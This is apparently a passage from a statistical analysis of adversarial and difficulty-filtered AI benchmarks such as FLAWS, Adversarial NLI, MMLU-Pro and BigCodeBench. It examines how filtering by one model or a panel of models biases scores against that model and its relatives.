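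How easy the survivors are depends on the errors that went in. Suppose the true rates in the pool are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The average rate among the survivors is the average of p weighted by each error's chance of surviving:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The share of survivors whose true rate is still above 20 percent is 0.8^(n + 1).

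| Runs, all of them misses | Share of the pool that survives | Average true rate of survivors | Survivors with a true rate above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| 5 | 17% | 14% | 26% |
| 14 | 7% | 6% | 4% |

Errors missed in three straight runs meet a target of 20 percent detection on average, but about two in five of them are individually above it. For any one error, a builder needs 14 misses in a row to reject a detection rate of 20 percent or more at the conventional 5 percent level, because an error with a rate of exactly 20 percent goes undetected through 13 runs with probability 0.055 and through 14 runs with probability 0.044.

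If the filter model searches the survivors of a single run again, its score in this example will rise from zero to about a third, even though the model has not improved. Some of the errors survived because they were hard, and others because the model missed them by chance and may find them on the next run. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the results used for filtering always make the survivors look harder than they are, unless the model's answers never vary.

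The size of the rebound depends on how consistent the detector is. After one run, the surviving errors have an average detection rate of m(1 − r), where m is the average rate in the whole pool and r is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same errors. An r of 1 means the detector finds the same errors every time, so it will never find a survivor. When chance alone determines which errors it finds, r is 0 and the survivors are no harder than the pool. If detection rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is one third.

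Some real data suggest higher consistency than that. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines 192,315 answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave to 91,573 problems, and predicts whether each answer is correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92 percent of the problems, the model had made only one other attempt. The predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (counting ties as half), is about 87 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. For a single yes-or-no result, the AUROC equals (1 + r)/2, so r is roughly 0.75. In a pool with an average rate of 50 percent, the items kept after one miss would then average about 13 percent, well below the 33 percent of the even spread.

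On problems like these, one run is a better filter than the table suggests. A search through a long paper may be less consistent, because a model can raise only some of the possible complaints and may choose different ones each time. FLAWS used a single search, so its results can't show how consistent GPT 5 and Gemini were.

### Did the errors in FLAWS meet the target?

GPT 5 and Gemini had predicted that every error reaching the search would be hard to find, but in the search they found 53 and 47 percent of them, respectively. In the final test, which used only errors that had survived the search, GPT 5 found 30.9 percent of its own errors and Gemini found 23.4 percent of its own. Conditions differed considerably between the prediction, the search and the final test.

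| | Forecast in the prompt filter | Search | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether a model asked to review the paper would find the error | Find the most serious errors, knowing that someone has altered the paper to break a claim | Find the most serious errors, with no hint |
| File format | PDF, in the imagined review | LaTeX source | PDF |
| Passages allowed | No limit given | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |
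| What counts as a find | Not defined | Edit similarity above 0.5 | Edit similarity above 0.5, or a match according to a second judge |
| GPT 5 | Under about 20% | 53% | 30.9% |
| Gemini | Under about 20% | 47% | 23.4% |

The forecasts could still be right despite the detection rates of 53 and 47 percent, because the errors should be easier to find in these tests than in the review described in the prompt. The hint lets the model look for a claim that no longer matches the method, and the LaTeX source keeps the formulas intact.

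The final test is closer to that review but not the same. Its prompt asks only for serious errors. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically for errors. A general review of the same PDFs might therefore have turned up fewer of the planted errors. The scoring can also raise the number of finds, because the second judge gives a detector another way to earn credit. On the sample that human annotators checked, the automatic scoring counted 68 finds and the annotators counted 63.

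Whether the final results meet the target depends mostly on how many guesses count. When only the top-ranked passage counts, GPT 5 finds 6.8 percent of its own errors and Gemini finds 7.6 percent of its own. With three passages, the figures are 14.7 and 19.0 percent, still under 20 percent. With six, they are just over it, at 23.4 and 23.0 percent. Between six and ten passages, GPT 5 gains another 7.5 points and Gemini almost nothing, largely because Gemini usually lists fewer passages. Its median answer on its own errors has four, compared with nine for GPT 5.

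Allowing one guess is a strict test, because the model has to rank the planted error as the worst problem in the entire paper. A human reviewer who reads all ten passages would count the error as found wherever it appeared in the list. By that more natural measure, GPT 5's errors miss the target of under 20 percent, with a detection rate of 30.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 26 to 37 percent). Gemini's errors may be close to the target, since their interval runs from about 20 to 28 percent.

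These detection rates are also averages over hundreds of errors, with one attempt at each. An average of 30 percent could mean that GPT 5 has a 30 percent chance of detecting each error, in which case no error meets the target. It could also mean that GPT 5 has a 60 percent chance with half of the errors and no chance with the rest, in which case half of them meet it. Only repeated runs on the same errors could distinguish the two cases.

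Selection would have lowered the detection rate even if nothing else had changed, so the whole drop from 53 to 31 percent should not be attributed to the hint and the file format. With a correlation of one third, the formula m(1 − r) implies that removing the errors a model found once would reduce GPT 5's rate from 53 to about 36 percent and Gemini's from 47 to about 32 percent. A somewhat higher correlation would explain the entire drop. The published results are not enough to separate these causes. A second search of the surviving errors, with the same prompt and the same LaTeX files, would separate them at a fraction of the original cost.

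The search raises doubts about how well the forecasts sorted the errors. GPT 5 rejected a far larger share of its errors than Gemini did, yet the models found similar shares of what remained. GPT 5 also rejected nearly all of its implementation errors as too easy, but in the searches these were among the harder ones. It found 39 percent of the implementation errors it had let through, compared with 63 percent of the assumption errors. Those few implementation errors may have been unusually hard, but Gemini let through nearly 90 percent of its own and found only 33 percent of them, compared with 44 percent of its assumption errors. GPT 5 may have written easier implementation errors than Gemini did, or it may have misjudged how easy they were. Only a search of the rejected errors could show which.

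### How well do language models predict difficulty?

Research on exam questions gives little reason to trust such forecasts. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college admission exams, given the correct answers, and compared the estimates with real students' results. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship, averaged 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34, and the older GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so a vote among several models would not fix the problem.

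The stronger models mostly err by underestimating difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked models to label questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. On its default setting, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard and 57 percent of them as easy. GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5 percent of the hard questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 labelled 43 percent correctly. GPT-5's labels agreed best with the true ones on its lowest reasoning setting. Wang, Jiao and colleagues suggest that capable models have a "curse of knowledge", meaning they cannot see what makes a question hard for someone who knows less. GPT-5 may have made the same mistake in FLAWS when it dismissed most of its errors as too easy.

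Those studies concern difficulty for people, but a filter has to predict difficulty for models. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, and then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. Li, Chen and colleagues found that models' difficulty estimates for exam questions predicted their own mistakes hardly better than chance. The results may differ partly because Barkan and colleagues asked each model directly about its own chances.

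*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) finds no sign that a model forecasting its own results, as in FLAWS, has special insight into its blind spots. The study trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each of them would answer MMLU questions correctly. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own results, and Qwen predicted Llama's better than Llama did. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) looks at whole tasks instead of single items, and finds that a model's rating of its own skill, given a description of the task, is also a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it will do.

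GPT 5 could have overestimated its detection rates overall, and so discarded errors that it would rarely find, yet still have let through many that it could easily find. Keeping only the items with the lowest forecasts also selects those whose forecasts happened to be too low, so by regression to the mean, their true rates will on average be higher than predicted. This effect is larger when the forecasts are less closely related to the true rates.

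None of these studies looks at planted errors in papers, and their results are only roughly comparable because they come from different tasks and models. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a single earlier attempt predicted success far better than chance without any judgement about the problem itself, while models asked to judge difficulty ranged from moderately useful to nearly useless. If the same holds for planted errors, one real search for an error predicts detection better than a forecast does, and the difficulty of GPT 5's half of FLAWS, where forecasts did most of the filtering, is less certain than that of the other half.

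## Does the filter penalise the model that did the filtering?

The filter certainly penalises the model that did the filtering if that model always gives the same answer to the same input. As in the example of the ten papers, it scores zero on the errors it missed, whether it originally found 1 percent of the errors or 99 percent, so its score contains no information about its ability.

Nie and colleagues trained a BERT model on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar but more varied set of sentence pairs. It scored 91.3 percent on SNLI but zero on the first round of Adversarial NLI. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets scored 47.6 percent on the first-round test set, though it beat BERT by only about one point on SNLI and four on MNLI. Most of RoBERTa's 48-point lead on the first-round test arose because the writers had been trying to fool BERT.

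### Circular analysis

Statisticians and neuroscientists call this kind of mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes it as using the same dataset to choose what to analyse and to do the analysis.

A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how selecting and measuring with the same data can create a false effect. A simulated brain region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. A researcher defines the region as the places that respond more to A than to D. Places where noise raised the response to A are more likely to qualify, so the selected region seems to respond more to A than to B, and the difference is statistically significant. The difference disappears when the researcher defines the region with independent data.

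Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) explain in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that selecting data is justified when the results would be statistically independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect. A difficulty filter cannot meet this condition for the model that did the filtering, because that model's wrong answers determine both which items stay and what it scores.

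Circular analysis usually favours the researcher's hypothesis. A difficulty filter lowers the filter model's score, which can benefit the builder by making the benchmark look hard. Phang and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to measure an adversarial dataset's difficulty with the model that helped create it.

The usual remedy for this penalty is to test the model on independent data. If the filter model's answers vary between runs, the nearest equivalent is to run it again on the kept set, but this removes only part of the penalty. After a single filtering run, regression to the mean raises the filter model's score from zero to m(1 − r), where m is its detection rate in the pool and r is the correlation between its runs. An outside model with the same detection rate in the pool scores m(1 − c), where c is the correlation between its results and the filter model's.

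With m = 50 percent, r = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the filter model scores 20 percent on the new run and the equally strong outsider scores 30 percent, a gap of 10 points. If the builder reuses the filter model's earlier answers, the gap is 30 points. The gap after a new run is m(r − c), so it disappears only if the filter model agrees with the outsider as much as it agrees with itself.

### Eighteen models as filters

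In 2021, Phang and colleagues looked for this remaining penalty using 18 pretrained language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used SNLI and MNLI for inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

AFLite filtered the evaluation items, but its simple classifiers were trained only on the training data. Each of the 18 models served in turn as the filter model, and all 18 took every resulting test.

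Phang and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of each model for filtering and evaluation. To get the embeddings for filtering, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on a tenth of the training data for the inference tasks, or on 5,000 examples for the multiple-choice tasks. For evaluation, they started again from the pretrained model and used the full training set. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs. The scored answers were therefore not the ones used to select the items, although both versions shared a pretrained base.

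Even so, almost every model ranked lower on the set filtered with its own base model than on the full evaluation set, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom and kept their rank.

Ranks are a crude measure here. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, and random guessing would give about 33. When scores are this close, a point or two can move a model several places. The order also changed erratically when an unrelated model did the filtering.

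There is good evidence that filtering a benchmark with a model's own base lowers that model's score. Random changes in rank would also tend to move the strongest models down, since a model in first place can only fall, but they would have moved some mid-ranked models up too, and none rose. The number of places a model falls doesn't show how many points it loses.

### Below the guessing floor

Adversarial NLI gives a clearer idea of the size of the penalty, because its writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. The table shows test scores from Nie and colleagues for four of their models. The first two models had the same training data, and neither RoBERTa model that the writers tried to fool had been trained on data from the round in which it was used.

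| Model | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI (first-round opponent) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, second-round opponent | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, third-round opponent | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |

RoBERTa beat BERT on SNLI, MNLI and the first round, but lost to it on both rounds written against RoBERTa. BERT's 3.5-point lead in the second round could be chance, since the test had 1,000 items. Its 6.7-point lead in the third round, which had 1,200 items, is harder to attribute to chance.

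The writers never tested their statements on the RoBERTa model in the second row, but in rounds 2 and 3 it still scored well below the 33 percent expected from guessing. Phang and colleagues got the same result with their own RoBERTa, while most of their other models scored around 33 percent on those rounds. A score of 22 percent means that a model systematically picked wrong labels, and the writers had looked for statements that made a RoBERTa model do that.

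Phang and colleagues saw signs of a similar penalty in AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions that people wrote to fool three models. Only two of those three were among the 18 models they tested, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

### One vote on a panel

When a single model does the filtering, its answer decides whether each item is kept. A larger panel would keep or remove most items regardless of how any one model answered. Li measures the effect of one model on a panel by replacing it with an outside model and finding which filtering decisions change.

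Suppose the builder keeps an item if fewer than k panel models solve it. The choice of the last panel model can affect the decision only when exactly k − 1 of the others solve the item. The builder then keeps the item if the last model fails and discards it if that model succeeds. If k or more of the others solve the item, the builder discards it whichever model is last, and if k − 2 or fewer solve it, the builder keeps it.

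Replacing the member with an outsider therefore changes the outcome only for borderline items on which the two disagree. Among these, the member's vote keeps the items it fails and removes the items it solves, while the outsider's vote does the reverse, so the member cannot score higher when it votes than when the outsider does.

Suppose models A, B, C and D attempt ten tasks, and the builder keeps the tasks that at most one model solves. An outside model, U, could replace A in the filter.

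| Task | How many of B, C and D solve it | A | U | Kept if A votes | Kept if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fails | fails | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | solves | fails | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0 | solves | solves | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0 | fails | solves | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1 | fails | solves | **yes** | **no** |
| 6 | 1 | solves | fails | **no** | **yes** |
| 7 | 1 | fails | fails | yes | yes |
| 8 | 1 | solves | solves | no | no |
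| 9 | 2 | fails | fails | no | no |
| 10 | 3 | solves | solves | no | no |

A and U each solve five of the ten tasks. If A votes, the filter keeps six tasks, of which A solves two and U solves three. If U votes, the filter also keeps six, but A solves three and U solves two. In both cases, the model on the panel solves one fewer task than the other, and the two kept sets differ only in tasks 5 and 6.

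The own-vote penalty is the member's score with the outsider voting minus its score with its own vote. Let a be the member's score when the outsider votes, and N the number of items in the kept set when the member votes. If e items stay only because the member votes and l items stay only when the outsider does, then:

penalty = [e × a + l × (1 − a)] / N

None of these terms can be negative, so the penalty cannot be negative either. For model A, the penalty is (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 6, or about 17 percentage points.

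This holds for any panel, pool and threshold, provided the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored. If the builder runs the panel member again, it may solve some borderline items that it failed the first time and fail some that it solved. The penalty can then shrink, and in principle it can become an advantage. The proof also compares a member's score only with the score it would get if it were off the panel, so it does not show that the member will score lower than any particular competing model.

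### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty with stored results from BigCodeBench and MMLU, drawing 100 random panels of models at each panel size and applying the published filtering rules to two versions of each panel. The same outside model replaced the studied model in one version and a different panel member in the other. The penalty was the difference between the studied model's scores on the two sets of items left after filtering.

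On BigCodeBench, a model on the filtering panel lost 4.07 points when the panel had 8 models (95 percent confidence interval 3.71 to 4.37) but only 0.39 points when it had 96. On MMLU, under the MMLU-Pro rule, a panel member lost 6.48 points when the panel had 8 models and 1.03 when it had 64.

The penalty shrinks as the panel grows because each member's vote is decisive on a smaller share of the items. Suppose, for simplicity, that the items range evenly from those no model solves to those every model solves, and that the members' answers to any one item are independent. On a panel of n models, the number of other members who solve a random item is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. One member's vote is therefore decisive on one item in n, or an eighth of the items with 8 members and about 1 percent with 96.

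If the penalty were exactly inversely proportional to the number of models in the panel, the product of the two would be constant. On BigCodeBench, the product stayed between 32 and 38 for panels of 4 to 96 models. On MMLU, it rose from 39 with 4 models to 66 with 32 or 64, so larger panels still reduced the penalty, but by less than inverse proportionality predicts.

BigCodeBench-Hard used every model on the leaderboard as its panel, so one model's vote probably mattered little. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, every panel member had to fail an exact-answer question for it to be included, so the members' screening answers to those questions would all score zero. Any points they later earned on those questions came from new answers.

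We can't assume that each of MMLU-Pro's eight panel members lost 6.48 points, because Li's panels were random and the published scores may not come from the answers used for filtering. In a BigCodeBench test, only about a third of the penalty carried over to the members' answers in another prompt format.

Li also estimated the penalty for five of the eight real MMLU-Pro filter models, using stored answers to the original MMLU questions that were separate from the answers used in the filtering. He compared each model with uninvolved systems of similar overall accuracy. On the questions that MMLU-Pro retained, the five filter models lost an average of 1.68 points more than their peers (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 1.97). To check whether this could be a coincidence, he repeated the calculation for 53,130 groups of five uninvolved systems, and none reached 1.68 points.

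The effect varied by model. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points relative to its peers and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Yi-6B did about one point better than its peers. A similar estimate on MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options, showed a loss of 1.57 points, but about one in seven groups of systems not involved in the filtering did at least as badly. The first result is therefore much better evidence of a penalty than the second. Neither fully isolates the filter's effect, because the MMLU-Pro team removed more questions in a later review and its release does not record the step at which each question was removed.

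A penalty of a few points can change the order of close rivals, but a strong model can still come first. When OpenAI built *FrontierScience*, a test of expert-level science, it discarded tasks that its internal models got right, and it expects the test to be "somewhat biased against these models". *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still scored highest among several frontier models in the first evaluations. Without a comparable set of unfiltered tasks, nobody can tell whether the filter reduced GPT-5.2's lead.

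### Five detectors on the two halves of FLAWS

GPT 5 filtered one half of *FLAWS* and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the other, so each model's performance on the errors it filtered can be compared with its performance on the errors it did not. Three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 and Grok 4, had no part in building either half.

Xi and colleagues knew that using the same model to insert and find errors might bias the results, so they left such cases out of the statistical model behind their overall ranking. GPT 5 ranked first based on its results on errors Gemini had inserted, but it also found more of the errors it had inserted itself than any other detector did.

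Gemini found the smallest share of errors both in the half it had filtered itself and in the half GPT 5 had filtered, so its low raw score on its own half isn't enough to show a penalty. A fair test has to allow for Gemini's lower overall detection rate and for the greater difficulty of GPT 5's half.

The last column of the table compares detection rates using log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of finding an error. A fall from 15 to 5 percent is a much bigger proportional change in the odds than a fall from 45 to 35 percent, although both are ten points. The column subtracts each detector's log odds on GPT 5's half from its log odds on Gemini's half, with ten passages allowed. It is calculated from the published detection rates and does not appear in *FLAWS*.

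| Detector | Gemini's half (448 errors) | GPT 5's half (265 errors) | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 0.39 |
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% (own errors) | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% (own errors) | 13.6% | 0.66 |

The three models that filtered neither half have an average difference of 0.49, which is an estimate of how much harder GPT 5's half is for such models. If filtering hurt GPT 5 on its own errors, its difference should be larger than 0.49. If filtering hurt Gemini, its difference should be smaller, because the penalty would lower its score on the easier half.

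GPT 5's difference is larger by 0.07, in the direction a penalty would predict. Based on the outsiders' results, it should have found 32.4 percent of its own errors, but it found 30.9 percent. Gemini's difference is larger by 0.17, but in the opposite direction. It should have found 20.5 percent of its own errors and found 23.4 percent.

FLAWS shows no clear own-filter penalty at any list length. The two estimated penalties average −0.05, a tiny advantage for the models that did the filtering, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.21. With lists of up to one, three or six passages, the average is −0.01, −0.10 or −0.08, respectively.

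That is weaker than showing that there is no penalty. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against reading a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent, because the data may simply be too few to detect it. For GPT 5 alone, the interval runs from −0.31 to 0.45. At the upper end, GPT 5 would have found about 41 percent of its own errors without the penalty, ten points more than it did. (These intervals treat the detectors' results as independent. All five searched the same papers, so an analysis of the individual errors would probably give narrower ones.)

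The formulas for a new run give a rough idea of how large a penalty FLAWS could have detected. In the search stage, GPT 5 found 53 percent of the errors it examined. If its runs had a correlation of 0.5 with one another and 0.3 with those of an equally able model that wasn't used in the filtering, GPT 5 would find 26.5 percent of the surviving errors and the other model 37.1 percent, a penalty of 0.49 in log odds. A penalty that large for both filter models would be hard to reconcile with the results. But if the correlation between GPT 5's runs were only 0.4, the penalty would be 0.23, just above the upper end of the interval for the average. A benchmark like FLAWS would need roughly 1,800 errors instead of 713 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a penalty of that size.

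There are also reasons to expect a small penalty in FLAWS. The final test used new answers, with a different prompt and file format from the search, so the proof about a member's own vote does not apply. In addition, most of the filtering in GPT 5's half came from forecasts. If a model has no special insight into its own weaknesses, as *Generalized Correctness Models* suggests, forecasts would not select errors that are especially hard for GPT 5. This explanation works less well for Gemini, because its own search did most of the filtering and its estimated penalty still has the wrong sign.

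A model's advantage in finding its own errors may also be cancelling out a real penalty. Besides filtering, GPT 5 and Gemini each wrote the errors in their own half, and a model asked to find a paper's most serious flaw may look first where it would have planted one. Each also listed the other passages that its errors affected, and these passages became part of the answer key. A new instance of the same model may tend to quote the same passages.

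The scoring could also help a model that is searching for its own errors. The second judge was an instance of the model that had inserted the error, so when GPT 5 searched for its own errors, another instance of GPT 5 helped to mark its answers. The automatic scoring agreed closely with human annotators overall, but the published comparison doesn't separate out cases where the detector and the judge were the same model.

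Xi and colleagues could separate the advantage from the penalty by running all five detectors on a random sample of errors taken just before the search stage. If GPT 5 and Gemini did better on their own errors in that sample than the outsiders' results predicted, writing the errors or marking the answers must have helped them. If that advantage was smaller among the errors that survived the search, the difference would be the penalty for filtering.

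## Does the penalty reach other models of the same family?

A difficulty filter can lower a model's score even if the builder never ran that model. The filter keeps items that the filter model missed, so any other model that tends to miss the same items will also do badly on them. Models from the same family are the obvious candidates, because they share a base model or a developer's methods, and often much of their training data.

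The formula for an outside model's score is m(1 − c), where m is the detection rate and c is the model's correlation with the filter model. This correlation should be higher for a model from the filter model's family than for an unrelated model. If m is 50 percent and c is 0.5 for the related model and 0.4 for the unrelated one, the related model scores 25 percent and the unrelated one 30 percent. The related model's disadvantage is m times the difference between the two correlations. If unrelated models' errors overlap with the filter model's just as much as a related model's do, the related model has no disadvantage, however far all the scores fall.

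### How much do related models' errors overlap?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between models, using 15 open models from five families. It used probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true, and recorded which false claims each probe classified as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With another type, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35.

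Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the gaps shrank to 0.07 and 0.04. When Gorbett and colleagues also restricted the comparison to models of similar size, neither gap was statistically significant. At a detection rate of 50 percent, gaps between 0.04 and 0.10 would lower the score of a model from the filter model's family by about two to five points compared with a model from another family. This estimate is rough because the probes used internal activity, while a benchmark scores written answers, though the overall correlation was similar for written answers.

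Gorbett and colleagues conclude that choosing models from different families hardly reduces shared error. With the first type of probe, and excluding families with only one model, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. But a difficulty filter widens this gap because it discards everything the filter model got right. Each probe wrongly accepted about 21 percent of the false claims. If a builder kept only the claims the filter model wrongly accepted, a model from the same family would get about 46 percent of them wrong and a model from another family about 43 percent, so the gap would grow from one point to three. With the other type of probe, the same calculation shows no disadvantage for a model from the same family.

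*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly, using more than 350 models. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Sharing a developer raised agreement there by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6.

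Those results show that models of the same family often make the same mistake when both are wrong. But a filter's effect on related models depends on whether they tend to be wrong on the same items. Two related models could often pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, yet fail together no more often than two unrelated models.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, come closer to measuring what a filter depends on. For five benchmarks, they estimated which items were unusually easy or hard for each of five families, after allowing for the models' abilities. They did this separately for models released by two different groups of owners. The two sets of estimates had correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, so an item that was unusually hard for one group's Llama models tended to be hard for the other group's as well. (Builders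 had already used models to filter three of these benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so filtering may have produced part of the pattern there.)

These shared weaknesses are large enough to affect close rankings. Zheng and Yang rescored the models on the half of the items that varied least between families. On four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of the cross-family pairs that had been within one point of each other changed places, 17 to 29 percentage points more than in random subsets with a similar mix of topics and difficulty. The fifth, WinoGrande, showed no such excess, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

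Errors can also overlap heavily between unrelated models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasting probably exaggerates the overlap, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got six of 46 hard science questions wrong, but the sample was too small to show that they chose the same wrong answers more often than chance. The larger study by Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models' wrong answers match more often, even when the models have different developers and architectures. On HELM, accuracy predicted this agreement much better than a shared developer did. Among the strongest models, filtering may therefore lower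 every model's score, and only slightly more for models in the same family as the one used to filter.

### Answers and models that never voted

When the builder scores a panel member on the same answers used for its vote, the member cannot gain from that vote, but another model of the same family can. In the example with ten tasks, A's vote added task 5, which A fails, and removed task 6, which A solves. A relative with the same results on those two tasks loses as much as A. A relative that solves task 5 and fails task 6 gains as much as A loses, and one that solves both or neither is unaffected.

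For any other set of answers, such as a relative's, the general formula is:

penalty = [e × (b − b<sub>e</sub>) + l × (b<sub>l</sub> − b)] / N

As before, e items are kept only when the member votes, l items are kept only when the outsider votes instead, and N is the total number of items kept when the member votes. The relative scores b on the set kept when the outsider votes, b<sub>e</sub> on the e items and b<sub>l</sub> on the l items. Replacing the outsider's vote with the member's lowers the relative's score if b<sub>e</sub> is below b and b<sub>l</sub> is above b.

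Li first tested how much of the penalty remains on a model's answers that were not used in the vote. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats: Complete, with a detailed description inside the code, and Instruct, with a shorter instruction in ordinary language. When eight models' Complete answers were used to vote, those models lost 4.05 points on Complete but only 1.24 points on Instruct. Across panels of 4 to 64 models, and whichever format was used for voting, the loss on the other format was 31 to 34 percent of the loss on the voting format. The scores of models outside the panel hardly changed on the same kept sets, so a general change in difficulty does not explain the loss.

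About two thirds of the penalty was therefore specific to those particular answers, due either to chance failures or to how the model handled that prompt. The remaining third persisted when the model was given a new prompt, which suggests a more lasting weakness on those tasks. Other models of the same family are most likely to share this part of the penalty.

To test relatives directly, Li divided each BigCodeBench family into models that could vote and models that never did. For each of seven families, he compared two kinds of eight-model panel. The concentrated panel included four models from the family. The other included only one, and the remaining three were replaced by models of similar ability from families not yet on the panel. The family's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on the concentrated panel's kept set than on the other panel's, relative to comparable models from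 families with the same number of models on both panels (95 percent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.80).

The loss was statistically clear for six of the seven families and ranged from 0.33 to just under 1 point. Mistral's estimated loss of 0.40 points could be due to chance. Li had decided in advance to treat any effect below one point as small.

The test probably understates what related models lose in practice. Even the more dispersed panel included one model from the family, so the 0.66-point loss reflects adding three more of its models, not all four. The panels also voted based on Complete answers, while the scores came from Instruct answers. If the prompt format matters as much for related models as for panel members, related models would lose more on a benchmark that uses the same prompt for filtering and scoring.

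Adding models to a panel does not necessarily reduce the part of the penalty that comes from relatives' votes. A larger random panel gives each vote less weight, but it also tends to include more members of the same family. On MMLU, a member of a 64-model panel lost 1.03 points from its own vote. The measured loss was about 1.7 points when Li replaced both the member and its relatives on the panel. Across panel sizes, the relatives' votes added between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU and between 0.09 and 0.25 on BigCodeBench, and these amounts did not fall steadily as the panels grew.

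### The descendants of Llama 2

MMLU-Pro is a real example of a concentrated panel, because Llama 2 models held four of its eight votes. Li compared five of the filter models with similar models outside the panel, and the two from the Llama 2 family lost the most on the retained questions. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the only panel members from their families, each lost about one point. But Yi-6B did better than its peers even though Yi models held two votes, so a family's share of the votes does not determine its loss.

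Fine-tuned descendants of the filter models give better evidence about whether the penalty reaches relatives, because they were not used to filter the questions. Li ranked 154 systems, including 79 such descendants, by their scores on the retained questions and again by their scores on all the MMLU questions in the same subjects. Of the 11,781 pairs, 36 reversed order by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. In all 36, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

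The retained questions are harder, which could by itself have caused some of this reshuffling, because many weaker systems scored so close to the 25 percent guessing floor that their order was largely noise. Li therefore drew random sets of questions with the same mix of subjects, estimated difficulty and correct answer letters. Of 770 pairs matching a descendant of Llama-2-7b with a system unrelated to the filter models, 315 changed order between the full set and the retained questions, compared with 34 to 44 between the full set and the matched random sets. Among 241 pairs in which both systems were unrelated to the filter models and scored at least 30 percent, 3 changed order on the retained questions, within the range of 1 to 5 for the matched sets.

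The matched sets were still up to about two points easier than the retained questions, but that difference seems too small to explain a gap between roughly 40 reversals and 315.

The later human review is a harder problem, because MMLU-Pro's release does not show which questions the review removed and which the filter removed. By matching text, Li found 6,580 of the 14,042 original questions in the release, which leaves 7,462 unmatched. The filter removed 5,886 questions. If all of those are among the unmatched, the other 1,576 were either removed in the later review or edited so that their text no longer matches.

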